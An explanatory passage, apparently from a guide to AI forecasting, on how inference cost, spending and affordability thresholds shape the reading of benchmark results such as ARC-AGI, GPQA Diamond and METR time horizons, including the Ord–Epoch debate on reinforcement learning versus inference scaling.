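A cost on a chart usually reflects the list price on the day of the test. If the provider halves its price a month later, the chart may still show the old cost. Repricing old results can also mislead. WeirdML's operators tested older models in mid-2025 and plotted them at their original release dates using mid-2025 prices. Hosts may have cut their prices for open-weight models since launch, so this method can make those models' early costs look too low and the later fall in price too small.

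Some points also rely on another model's price. In a footnote on its leaderboard page, ARC Prize said it had based some costs on the price of Gemini 3 Pro and would retest the model it had estimated costs for once Google released it.

Unreleased models are mostly absent from the leaderboard. ARC Prize may test one early, but its policy allows it to publish the results up to 30 days after public release. It also verifies commercial models only from providers whose APIs (the services through which programs call a model) take in more than $10 million a month, so a cheap model from a small company may be missing. A forecaster who treats the leaderboard's frontier as the limit of what exists will be late to recognize what expensive models can do and may overestimate prices at the cheap end.

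Even a released model can lack a score or a price at some effort levels. Claude Opus 4.8 has no ARC-AGI-2 score at maximum effort because the API kept timing out. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher score has no price because it came from an effort level that customers can't buy.

ARC Prize's main chart also doesn't show speed. Two systems with the same score and cost appear at the same point even if one answers in seconds and the other takes an hour. Artificial Analysis reports time per task, so its figures are the better source when a user has to wait for the answer.

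### Dollars, tokens, FLOP or time

Dollars are the natural unit for most forecasts of how much a system will be used, since buyers compare its price with what the work is worth to them. Dollars also put models of different sizes on one scale. But a dollar figure depends on both the amount of computation and the seller's pricing, so it can change while the technology stays the same.

Counting tokens avoids that problem but ignores differences in price per token. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, while its cost per task on the Intelligence Index was 1.75 times as high. If the mix of input and output was similar, Astra used about 30% fewer tokens, which made it more efficient by token count even though it cost more per task. Token counts therefore work best for comparing runs of the same model.

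FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, would be the best measure of computation itself, and would suit a forecast of how many tasks a given stock of chips could handle. Outsiders can rarely obtain it for a closed model, because the provider doesn't disclose how much arithmetic each token takes. Organisers can enforce a FLOP limit only when they control the code. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes one such contest, unrelated to ARC Prize. It allows about 2.2 trillion operations for each small neural network that an entry processes, and prohibits any computation outside the software that counts them.

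Time is easy to measure and sometimes the only figure available. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in 2024 without efficiency figures, ARC Prize reported that the model took 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.3 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with almost the same score. But time also depends on parallel runs and how busy the provider's servers are. In the Astra tests, on games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times faster. Estimating the computation saved from running time would give about 73%, compared with 49% from the token count.

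The choice of unit matters even more in comparisons with people. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents a game as electricity, about 19,000 times less. The second figure may interest someone studying how efficient intelligence can be, but an employer deciding whether to use an AI system would have to pay human workers the first.

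## Separating better models from bigger budgets

Record scores on a benchmark rise over time because developers release better models and testers spend more on each task. A forecaster who extends the trend needs to know how much each contributed, since budgets can't keep multiplying for long. If most of a year's gain came with ten times the spending, repeating that gain may take another tenfold increase.

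### Score against time, with and without cost

In the March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate better models from bigger budgets using two regressions (formulas fitted to past results). They combined test results from Epoch AI with prices from Artificial Analysis to estimate what each model cost to run on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (another set of real software bugs), and a practice version of the AIME exam.

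Both regressions predict the log-odds of the score. If a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, its log-odds are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. On this scale a model can keep improving at a steady rate without ever passing 100%. The two formulas are:

log-odds = *α* + *β*ₜ × years

log-odds = *α* + *β*ₜ × years + *β*ₚ × log(cost)

In the first formula, the time coefficient *β*ₜ measures how fast scores rose regardless of spending, while in the second it measures how fast they rose among systems that cost the same. If *β*ₜ is smaller in the second, some of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending. The table shows the results for systems on the cost-score frontier.

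| Benchmark | Systems | Time coefficient, cost ignored | Time coefficient, cost held fixed | Cost coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| AIME (practice version) | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed lowers the trend coefficient by 48%, from 1.30 to 0.68. A system that starts at 50% would reach 79% in a year with the first coefficient and 66% with the second. Holding cost fixed removes 19% of the trend on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on AIME.

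Only the GPQA Diamond result is reasonably firm. The drop there is 0.62, compared with a standard error of 0.22 for the original coefficient. On the other two benchmarks the drop is smaller than the standard error, and SWE-bench Verified has only 13 systems.

The choice of systems could also have exaggerated the effect of cost. Frontier systems by definition score higher than everything cheaper, so cost and score are almost bound to be correlated among them. But when Gundlach and colleagues used all 138 models with GPQA Diamond results, the time coefficient still fell, from 0.96 to 0.59.

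A more expensive system may use a larger model, not just run the same model for longer. The regression therefore measures how much progress came with higher spending, which differs slightly from how much a bigger budget would have improved an unchanged model's results.

### The record-setters don't fit the pattern

The result changes when the regression includes only the models that set records. For the seven record-setters on GPQA Diamond, the time coefficient is 1.00 whether or not the regression includes cost, and the cost coefficient is close to zero (−0.021).

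There was probably almost nothing left for cost to explain, since release dates alone account for 97% of the variation in the seven models' log-odds. It is less likely that cost and date rose so closely together that no regression could separate them, because the standard error of the time coefficient should then have jumped when cost was added, and it rose only from 0.076 to 0.100.

The results for record-setting models on the other benchmarks are no clearer. On SWE-bench Verified, the time coefficient falls from 1.00 to 0.77. On AIME, it rises from 2.50 to 3.30, and the cost coefficient is negative, which would imply that spending more lowers the score. Each of these regressions includes only five models, too few to take such a result seriously.

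The paper puts the GPQA Diamond record trend 48% above the cost-adjusted trend, but this compares a coefficient of 1.00 for record-setters with 0.68 for frontier systems. It therefore doesn't show that higher spending accounted for half of the rise in the record. The same comparison gives 12% for SWE-bench Verified and 14% for AIME.

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available under various cost limits, a method that doesn't depend on the regression. On GPQA Diamond, progress under the tighter limits was slower and had levelled off. On the other two benchmarks, scores grew at a similar rate whatever the limit. Both methods suggest that spending mattered most on GPQA Diamond.

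On that benchmark, 0.68 is the better figure for forecasting next year's results at a fixed budget. The 1.00 figure is better for forecasting the next record, provided that spending at the top keeps growing as it has.

### How many months a tenfold budget is worth

Gundlach and colleagues don't convert their coefficients into months, but the calculation is simple. A tenfold increase in budget adds *β*ₚ to the log-odds, and a year of progress at constant cost adds *β*ₜ, so the increase is equivalent to *β*ₚ ÷ *β*ₜ years of progress. This assumes the formula uses the base-10 logarithm of cost. The paper's formula has only "log", and with natural logarithms the answer would be 2.3 times as large.

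The logarithms in the table must be base 10, because natural logarithms don't fit the paper's other figures. From the same data, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 11.7-fold on AIME. Reconstructing these rates from the table's coefficients and the share of variation that each regression explains gives 5.4, 4.4 and 12.6 with base 10, but 2.1, 1.9 and 3.0 with natural logarithms.

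| Benchmark | Calculation | Months of progress per tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.57 ÷ 0.68 × 12 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 ÷ 0.89 × 12 | 10 |
| AIME (practice version) | 1.50 ÷ 2.20 × 12 | 8 |

Using all models instead of only frontier systems gives 7 to 10 months. These are rough figures derived from the paper's coefficients, not its own estimates. The paper gives a much shorter period for AIME, where a model costing $0.10 matched the performance of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier. For the seven GPQA Diamond record-setters, the same division gives zero months.

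Suppose the best score on a benchmark like GPQA Diamond rises from 60% to 80% in a year, while the cost per question rises from $0.10 to $1. The log-odds rise by 0.98. The tenfold increase in spending accounts for 0.57 of that, which leaves 0.41, or about seven months of progress at constant cost. A forecaster who ignored the spending would have counted the whole rise as a full year's progress.

The coefficients also show why the three benchmarks differ. Controlling for cost lowers the time coefficient by the cost coefficient multiplied by the yearly growth in log cost. On GPQA Diamond, a fall of 0.62 and a cost coefficient of 0.57 imply that frontier systems became about 12 times as expensive each year. On the other two benchmarks, cost only about doubled each year. A tenfold increase in spending improved results more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond, but spending on AIME grew much less.

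### The best model keeps getting more expensive

The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The price per token was generally falling over the same period, but costs still rose because record scores came from larger models that generated more tokens. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the next record takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times as much.

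Such growth can't last very long. A benchmark run that costs $100 today would cost $2,700 in three years if costs tripled every year, and about $583,000 if they grew eighteenfold every year. Any forecast that extends the record trend for several years also assumes costs like these, unless better models account for more of the improvement.

In December 2025, Ord looked for the same pattern in agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* The evidence was a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing how each model's time horizon changed with spending. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As spending increased, every model's horizon rose and then levelled off, while the line for humans kept rising.

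Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that part of the trend in time horizons comes from unsustainable spending.

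The dollar figures are probably too high. Ord notes that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's price. The method also overstates the hourly rate, because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes with much longer tasks, which the budget must also cover. The chart includes so few models that the trend in hourly cost is weaker evidence than the levelling-off of each curve.

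### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

The regressions describe past spending, but Ord has also argued that future gains will depend mostly on inference. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models. This training makes a model better at a given length of reasoning, and it also teaches the model to make use of much longer reasoning, which costs more every time the model runs.

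In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord measured the effects of a better model and a bigger token budget by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Anthropic model it was probably built on. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and checked how far below the line the earlier model scored. That gap is the gain at the same token count, and the rest of the improvement came with more tokens.

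| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain with longer working | Share from longer working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME (practice version) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model. The earlier model could not have gained 28 points just by writing more, because it hadn't learned to use such long working. The gain required both the training and the extra tokens, but Ord's method attributes all of it to inference. This is a fair way to identify which gains users must keep paying for, but not to explain what caused them.

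The 92% for AIME need not conflict with the regression, where holding cost fixed removed only 15% of the trend, because the two methods cover different changes. Ord compared two models from when long reasoning first arrived. The regression also covers the period afterwards, when reasoning models such as o3-mini reached high AIME scores for a few cents per problem. A capability can depend heavily on token use when it first appears and much less a year later.

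In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord asked whether more reinforcement learning could replace the extra inference. The main evidence was a pair of charts from the launch of o1, both showing AIME scores as compute grew a hundredfold. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, which is roughly half the slope. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, half the slope means that the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

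Later OpenAI charts looked similar. Scores on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and then o3 as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 and needed about a third of the tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts.

Reinforcement learning at first added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, so a tenfold increase raised the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in late 2025 that one or two more cheap increases were possible, and that most later gains from this kind of training would have to come from using more reasoning tokens per task.

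### The reply from Epoch AI

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Denain accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for those steps each time, but objects to the 10,000-fold figure because it relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis.

Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on it, which confirmed the hundredfold range, so the missing numbers are less of a problem than the small number of points. Small errors in reading the slope lead to large errors in the estimated compute multiple. Taken literally, a rise from 33% to 66% per hundredfold increase means that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute, rather than 10,000 times.

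Better training methods would have the same effect on a larger scale. Denain points to a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks, although the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI doubled its slope, the 10,000-fold requirement would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Denain also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient while it was still a small share of the cost.

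*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) supports the view that methods matter. In its experiments, training recipes differed in the score at which they leveled off, and some design choices mainly changed how much compute it took to get there. The researchers used smaller runs to predict the results of a run of 100,000 chip-hours. The curves were S-shaped, so a straight line fitted to part of one is a poor guide to where it levels off.

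In the reply, Denain also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make the burden on users temporary. Denain adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that their predecessors couldn't do with any amount of inference, so an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute doesn't apply to those tasks.

The 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast. Ord's more modest claim, that reasoning models tend to make their first gains by generating more text, is much safer to use, and Denain agrees with it.

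### Where extra spending stops helping

A score can keep rising with each doubling of the token budget even as the gain per token shrinks. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, one small open model gained about 5 points on AIME problems per doubling as its budget rose from 500 to 2,000 tokens, and almost 9 points from the next doubling, to 4,000. Forecasters can check for a plateau by seeing whether the next doubling, or the next tenfold increase, still adds points.

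McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which is also the source of the AISI results on serial and parallel compute. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual, let them resubmit answers, and ran every task several times. The table shows the average gain beyond the largest budget evaluators typically use.

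| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

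The small gain on Terminal-Bench came from a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

Even the large gains are much smaller than Ord's rule implies. Under that rule, 100 times the inference raises a score from 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Scores rose by 11.7 points per tenfold increase on FrontierMath and by about 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A task also counted as solved if any submission was right, which is more generous than most real use.

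Some newer systems gain almost nothing from extra inference compute. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports that combining three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra changed its average score by half a point or less while using three times as many tokens. Choosing the best run for each task using the reference answers added 4.5 points, so the runs differed in quality, but the system failed to identify the best one. Higher reasoning effort didn't help either, but it used only 12% more tokens, which is too small an increase to show much.

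An agent can also use extra compute to refine a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On easier benchmarks, giving the agent more tokens clearly improved results, mostly early on. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents kept adjusting their initial strategy instead of finding a better one.

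The months-per-tenfold calculation doesn't work when an older model can't do a task at any budget. To see how common this is, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two separate runs, how many tokens it needed for those tasks, and how reliably it solved them. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis. They used fewer tokens on four of the six, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

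The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, also levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than their successors. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress within a budget of 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, so more tokens would probably not have taken it much further.

METR (2026), in a July note on ways to measure ability, concludes that new models seem to improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that were almost out of reach for earlier models at any cost. A single efficiency figure therefore probably can't describe progress, as it could if each new model did the same work for a fixed fraction of the old cost.

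Model size can make a similar difference between models released on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On SciCode, a difficult scientific programming test, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model's score rose more.

When a new model sets a record at high cost, the most useful evidence is a run of the previous model at the same budget. If the previous model comes close, most of the gain came from spending. If its score levels off well below the record, the new model is better, and a larger budget for the previous one wouldn't have closed the gap. When nobody has published such a run, a reasonable first estimate is that a tenfold increase in budget raises scores about as much as 8 to 10 months of model progress, but only on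 benchmarks where the previous model already solves a fair share of the tasks.

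## Deciding what price counts as affordable

A price of $4,560 was far too high for one grid puzzle, but it would have been low for a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. The affordability threshold, the cost per task below which a capability counts as usable, therefore depends on what the forecast is about. If the demonstrated cost is far above the threshold, the forecaster should discount the result heavily and expect a wait. If it is below, the capability is already usable for that purpose, even if few people can pay for it.

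### How the threshold depends on the question

For forecasts about replacing paid work, the highest affordable price is roughly what it would cost to have a person do the same task. Ord notes that each tenfold increase in inference compute can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, so the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people. Policymakers could then watch demonstrations of such systems, and safety researchers could study them, before the systems had much effect on the economy.

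The wage isn't a strict limit, because an employer may pay more for faster work, or for work too dangerous or secret to give to people. Ben West, a participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), also doubts that a task twice as long is always worth exactly twice as much, as a constant hourly wage would imply.

An open problem only needs to be solved once, so the most a scientific discovery can cost and still be affordable is the value of one success. A funder who values a solution at $1 million can justify spending up to $10,000 on an attempt with a 1% chance of working. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release cost very roughly $1,700 to $17,100 per full solution, including failed attempts. Even the upper figure is only a month or two of a mathematician's salary, so cost is almost no reason to discount results like these.

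For misuse, the threshold is the attacker's budget. Ord points out that someone who wants only a few successes, such as the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can benefit from spending heavily on each one. At $4,560 a task, a budget of $100,000 covers 21 tasks. Ord gives no dollar figure for such budgets, so a forecaster has to assume one and state it. Cost matters much more for large-scale misuse. A group running thousands of frauds a day needs each one to pay for itself. Stealing a model wouldn't help much, because the group would still have to pay for inference.

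For automating AI research, the threshold is what a laboratory will pay from its own computing budget. A laboratory can run its best model on a few important problems long before customers could afford to. Replacing its whole coding staff requires a much lower cost per task.

The table applies these thresholds to an invented system that solves a task for $5,000.

| Question | Threshold | Discount for cost |
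|---|---|---|
| Will it replace people who solve puzzles for $5? | $5 | Very large, since the price must fall 1,000-fold |
| Will it replace an engineer for a 40-hour task at $120 an hour? | $4,800 | Almost none |
| Will it solve a problem worth $1 million? | $1 million | None |
| Could an attacker with $100,000 succeed once? | $100,000 | None |
| Will a laboratory use it on its hardest research problems? | A small part of its computing budget | Usually none |
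| Will it replace a laboratory's coding staff? | The computing budget divided by the amount of work | Anything from none to very large |

### Longer tasks and larger shares

The wage threshold is higher for longer tasks, because a person also charges more for them. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt uses this point to separate two explanations for the rising cost per task. Models now complete tasks that would take a person longer, and they may also be using more compute as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second change brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

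Suppose an old model does one-hour tasks for $3 each, while a person charges $100. A new model does ten-hour tasks for $30 each, while a person charges $1,000. The model's cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 3% of what the person charges. If the new model instead costs $300 per task, that is 30% of what the person charges. If the model's cost then rose another hundredfold while the person's charge rose another tenfold, the model would cost three times as much as the person.

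Greenblatt expects the cost of using a model to rise in proportion to task length at first, as the cost of human work does. Once the model nears the limit of its ability, further gains become expensive. A better model can do longer tasks before reaching that point. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models improving in this way, while the gold-medal results at that year's Mathematical Olympiad probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost. Greenblatt's charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of growth took place.

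Where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt thinks there may be a wide range in which eight times the inference compute doubles the length of task a model can do. Each doubling would then multiply the model's cost as a share of human cost by four. Starting from 3%, two doublings would raise the share to 48% and a third to 192%.

### How much models cost compared with people

Ord's study of METR's chart suggested that the share was rising. Ord worked out each model's hourly cost at its limit and the lowest hourly cost it reached at any task length. The lowest costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Both measures tended to be higher for models that could do longer tasks. Ord concluded that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend in time horizons.

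A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. It found that current frontier models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend in that share from older models to newer ones. The data include token counts for most runs and the human cost of each task. The analyst multiplied the tokens by each model's price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and divided the result by the human cost. The main figure for each model is the median over successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times that model's 50% time horizon.

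The analyst also calculated the longest task a model could complete at least half the time without exceeding a given share of human cost. With the limit at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost, this length doubled about every three months, much as it did with no limit.

The two methods give very different costs for GPT-5. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. The analyst estimates that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model, because the budget also covers much longer tasks. In February 2026, Ord described the METR analysis as only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". Epoch AI adds that every model in the analysis was among the best available at release, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the same ability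 later became.

The 3% figure also has weaknesses. It covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failures raised the share noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed it little for most other models. METR also used different harnesses for different models. Critics of its data say METR estimated the human time for most of the longer tasks instead of measuring it, which would make the human cost a guess too.

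A median also doesn't reflect how much the most expensive runs cost. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) read an earlier METR chart as showing that agents were about 30 times cheaper than people in the median case, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. The median matches the 3% figure, but a company's total bill depends on the average, so 10% to 20% of the human cost would have been the safer figure for a budget.

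Some of the assumptions probably make the share too high. The analyst weighted input and output prices equally, although agents usually use far more input tokens than output tokens. OpenRouter also charged twice Anthropic's own price for one of the models.

On balance, the reanalysis is better evidence about the trend because it uses more models and the cost of individual runs. A constant share is a reasonable starting assumption for software agents, but it doesn't hold for every benchmark. When the tasks stay the same, so does the human cost, and any rise in cost per task raises the share. The 3- to 18-fold yearly increases that Gundlach and colleagues found on three such benchmarks therefore raised the share by the same factor, though from a low base. On AIME, o1's 52 cents per problem was still under 3% of the $20 that Erol and colleagues assumed for an expert.

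### Paying for failures and for checking

An agent that succeeds half the time also fails half the time, and somebody has to find out which attempts worked. If the buyer checks every attempt, the cost-of-pass formula gains one term:

cost of a verified success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose hiring a person to do a task costs $1,000. A model's attempt costs $30, or 3% of that, and succeeds half the time. Checking each attempt costs $50. A verified success then costs ($30 + $50) ÷ 0.5 = $160 on average, or 16% of the human cost. The table shows how this changes with the attempt cost, the checking cost and the success rate.

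| Case | Calculation | Cost of a verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | ($30 + $50) ÷ 0.5 | $160 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | ($3 + $50) ÷ 0.5 | $106 |
| Checking ten times cheaper | ($30 + $5) ÷ 0.5 | $70 |
| 90% success rate | ($30 + $50) ÷ 0.9 | $89 |
| 5% success rate | ($30 + $50) ÷ 0.05 | $1,600 |

Checking makes up $100 of the original $160, so even free inference would cut the cost by only 37.5%. A forecast based only on falling token prices will overstate the savings on work like this. The model is cheaper than the person as long as it succeeds on more than 8% of attempts.

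The $160 figure also assumes that a failed task is worth trying again. A 50% success rate could instead mean that the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. In that case the buyer should try each task once, check the result and pay a person to do the failed tasks. The average cost per task is then $80 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $580, more than three times as much. Both cases can produce the same average score, so forecasters should look for results from repeated runs on the same tasks.

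Mistakes in checking can cost even more. In the retry example, if the checker approves one in ten wrong answers, about 9% of the approved answers are wrong. If each undetected error costs $5,000 to fix, an approved answer costs $600 on average, of which only $145 pays for attempts and checking.

Retries are less useful on long tasks. *Agent economics*, a simple model of when agents are worth using, starts from Ord's idea that an agent's chance of success has a half-life. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of one length, it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. In this model, the cost per success rises exponentially with task length, while the cost of a person rises only in proportion to it, so beyond some length the agent is more expensive.

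If an attempt and its check together always cost 8% of the human cost, as in the original example, the agent is worth using on tasks up to about 3.6 times its time horizon. Making inference ten times cheaper extends this to only 4.2 times, so longer time horizons matter far more here than lower prices. The limit is probably less sharp than this calculation suggests, because Ord has since accepted evidence that success declines more slowly on long tasks than it would with a constant half-life.

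AIs can do much more on a budget that matches the human cost when their work is easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt tentatively put the time horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, assuming that the budget for tokens and experiments matched the human cost. The task length at which a model would succeed 90% of the time was probably much shorter. A forecast of what companies could do if they spent as much on AI as on people should therefore be more optimistic than one based on typical benchmark budgets, at least for work of this kind.

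### What people cost on ARC's puzzles

Human costs can be almost as uncertain as model costs. When ARC Prize announced the o3 preview's result, it said a person would solve an ARC-AGI-1 task for roughly $5, and its only explanation for the figure was "we know, we did that".

A separate experiment on the same puzzles suggests that the figure is about right. *H-ARC* (2024) recruited 948 people online for 400 evaluation tasks. About 10 people completed each task, so each person did roughly 4.3 tasks. Each was paid $10 and a possible $1 bonus, so an attempt cost about $2.30. At the 64.2% success rate that ARC Prize lists for the average person on ARC-AGI-1, each correct solution cost about $3.60, before any recruitment platform fees.

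For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reported a human cost of $17 per task, to reflect what it had paid. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending a session, plus $5 for each task they solved, and only 70% of those who registered turned up. ARC Prize thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5 a task.

ARC Prize didn't publish how it calculated the $17. Subtracting the $5 reward leaves $12 per task for attendance, which implies about 10 to 12 tasks per session. But participants averaged 2.3 minutes per task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, so a 90-minute session could fit up to 39 tasks, which would lower the attendance fee to $3 to $4 per task. Idle time may explain part of the difference, or ARC Prize may have counted only some of the tasks.

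The sessions were also a poor test of what people can do with steady effort. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that participants had a fixed 90 minutes, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks for easier ones. The ARC-AGI-3 tests had a similar problem. Participants received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a few people rushed through the games with little effort and often abandoned the difficult ones.

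ARC Prize's launch table gives the $17 cost per task both for the average person, who scored 60%, and for a human panel, which scored 100%. The panel's score means only that at least two people solved each task. If nine or ten people try each task at $17 per attempt, the panel costs $153 to $170 per task. A forecaster comparing people with a system that scores close to 100% should therefore use a threshold well above $17.

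Another way to price the work is by time alone. At $20 an hour, 2.3 minutes of work costs 77 cents, and at the $120 an hour in METR's chart it costs $4.60. Reasonable thresholds for one person's attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 task therefore range from under $1 to $17. For a forecast about replacing paid puzzle-solvers, $2 to $5 is the best range, since an employer with regular work wouldn't pay a new attendance fee for every dozen tasks.

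The choice of price limit mattered when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, far below $17 but only slightly below $2. It matters much less now that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 61.4%, about the same as the average person, at $0.04 per task.

### The cost condition in AI 2027

Some forecasts include an affordability threshold in the definition of the capability they predict. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, includes the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which Lifland and Jurkovic define by cost and speed as well as skill. Using 5% of its computing budget, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

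Together, these conditions require the agents to produce 900 times the output of the engineering staff. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and has 1,000 research engineers. The agents would have to do 900,000 engineer-years of work for $500 million, which is about $560 per engineer-year, or 28 cents an hour. A model that cost $10 an hour would fall far short of the definition even if it matched the best engineer on every task.

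Lifland and Jurkovic expected the cost and speed condition to add only a modest delay, based on how quickly prices had fallen. One of their methods estimates the time needed to close the cost and speed gap, starting from a model that can do the work at human cost and speed. Lifland's median was 6.9 months, with an 80% range of 1 to 48 months, and Jurkovic's was 6 months. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of 13.5 months. These estimates assume progress at the 2024 rate, so the gap would close sooner if AI sped up research. The other method extrapolates METR's time horizons and adds only 4 months for cost and speed, because agents in METR's tests were already cheaper and faster than people.

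The same forecasters have since adopted an easier condition. The main coding milestone in their updated model, described in AI Futures (2025), is an "automated coder" that must replace a project's entire coding staff using 5% of the project's compute. It no longer has to provide 900 times the output. For the invented company above, the 5% budget comes to $500,000 per engineer-year, or $250 an hour, which is more than many engineers cost.

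Both definitions set the threshold as a share of compute, so the threshold rises as the laboratory buys more chips. If the invented company doubled its computing budget and kept the same number of engineers, it could afford an automated coder at $500 an hour, even if the price of inference hadn't fallen.

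## Estimating how fast the price of a score falls

A forecaster who knows what a demonstration cost and what buyers can afford still needs to know how fast the price will fall. The usual measure is the annual decline factor, or how many times cheaper a given score becomes in one year. With a factor of 10, a task that costs $100 today will cost $10 in a year and $1 in two. Published estimates range from below 2 to 900, largely because researchers have measured different things.

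### Fitting a line to the lowest prices

The researcher first fixes a score on one benchmark, then finds the cheapest system that reached at least that score at each date. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

log₁₀(price) = *a* − *b* × years

The annual decline factor is 10 to the power *b*. The table shows the data behind a well-known estimate by Epoch AI. It lists the models that matched or beat GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond at a new lowest price.

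| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
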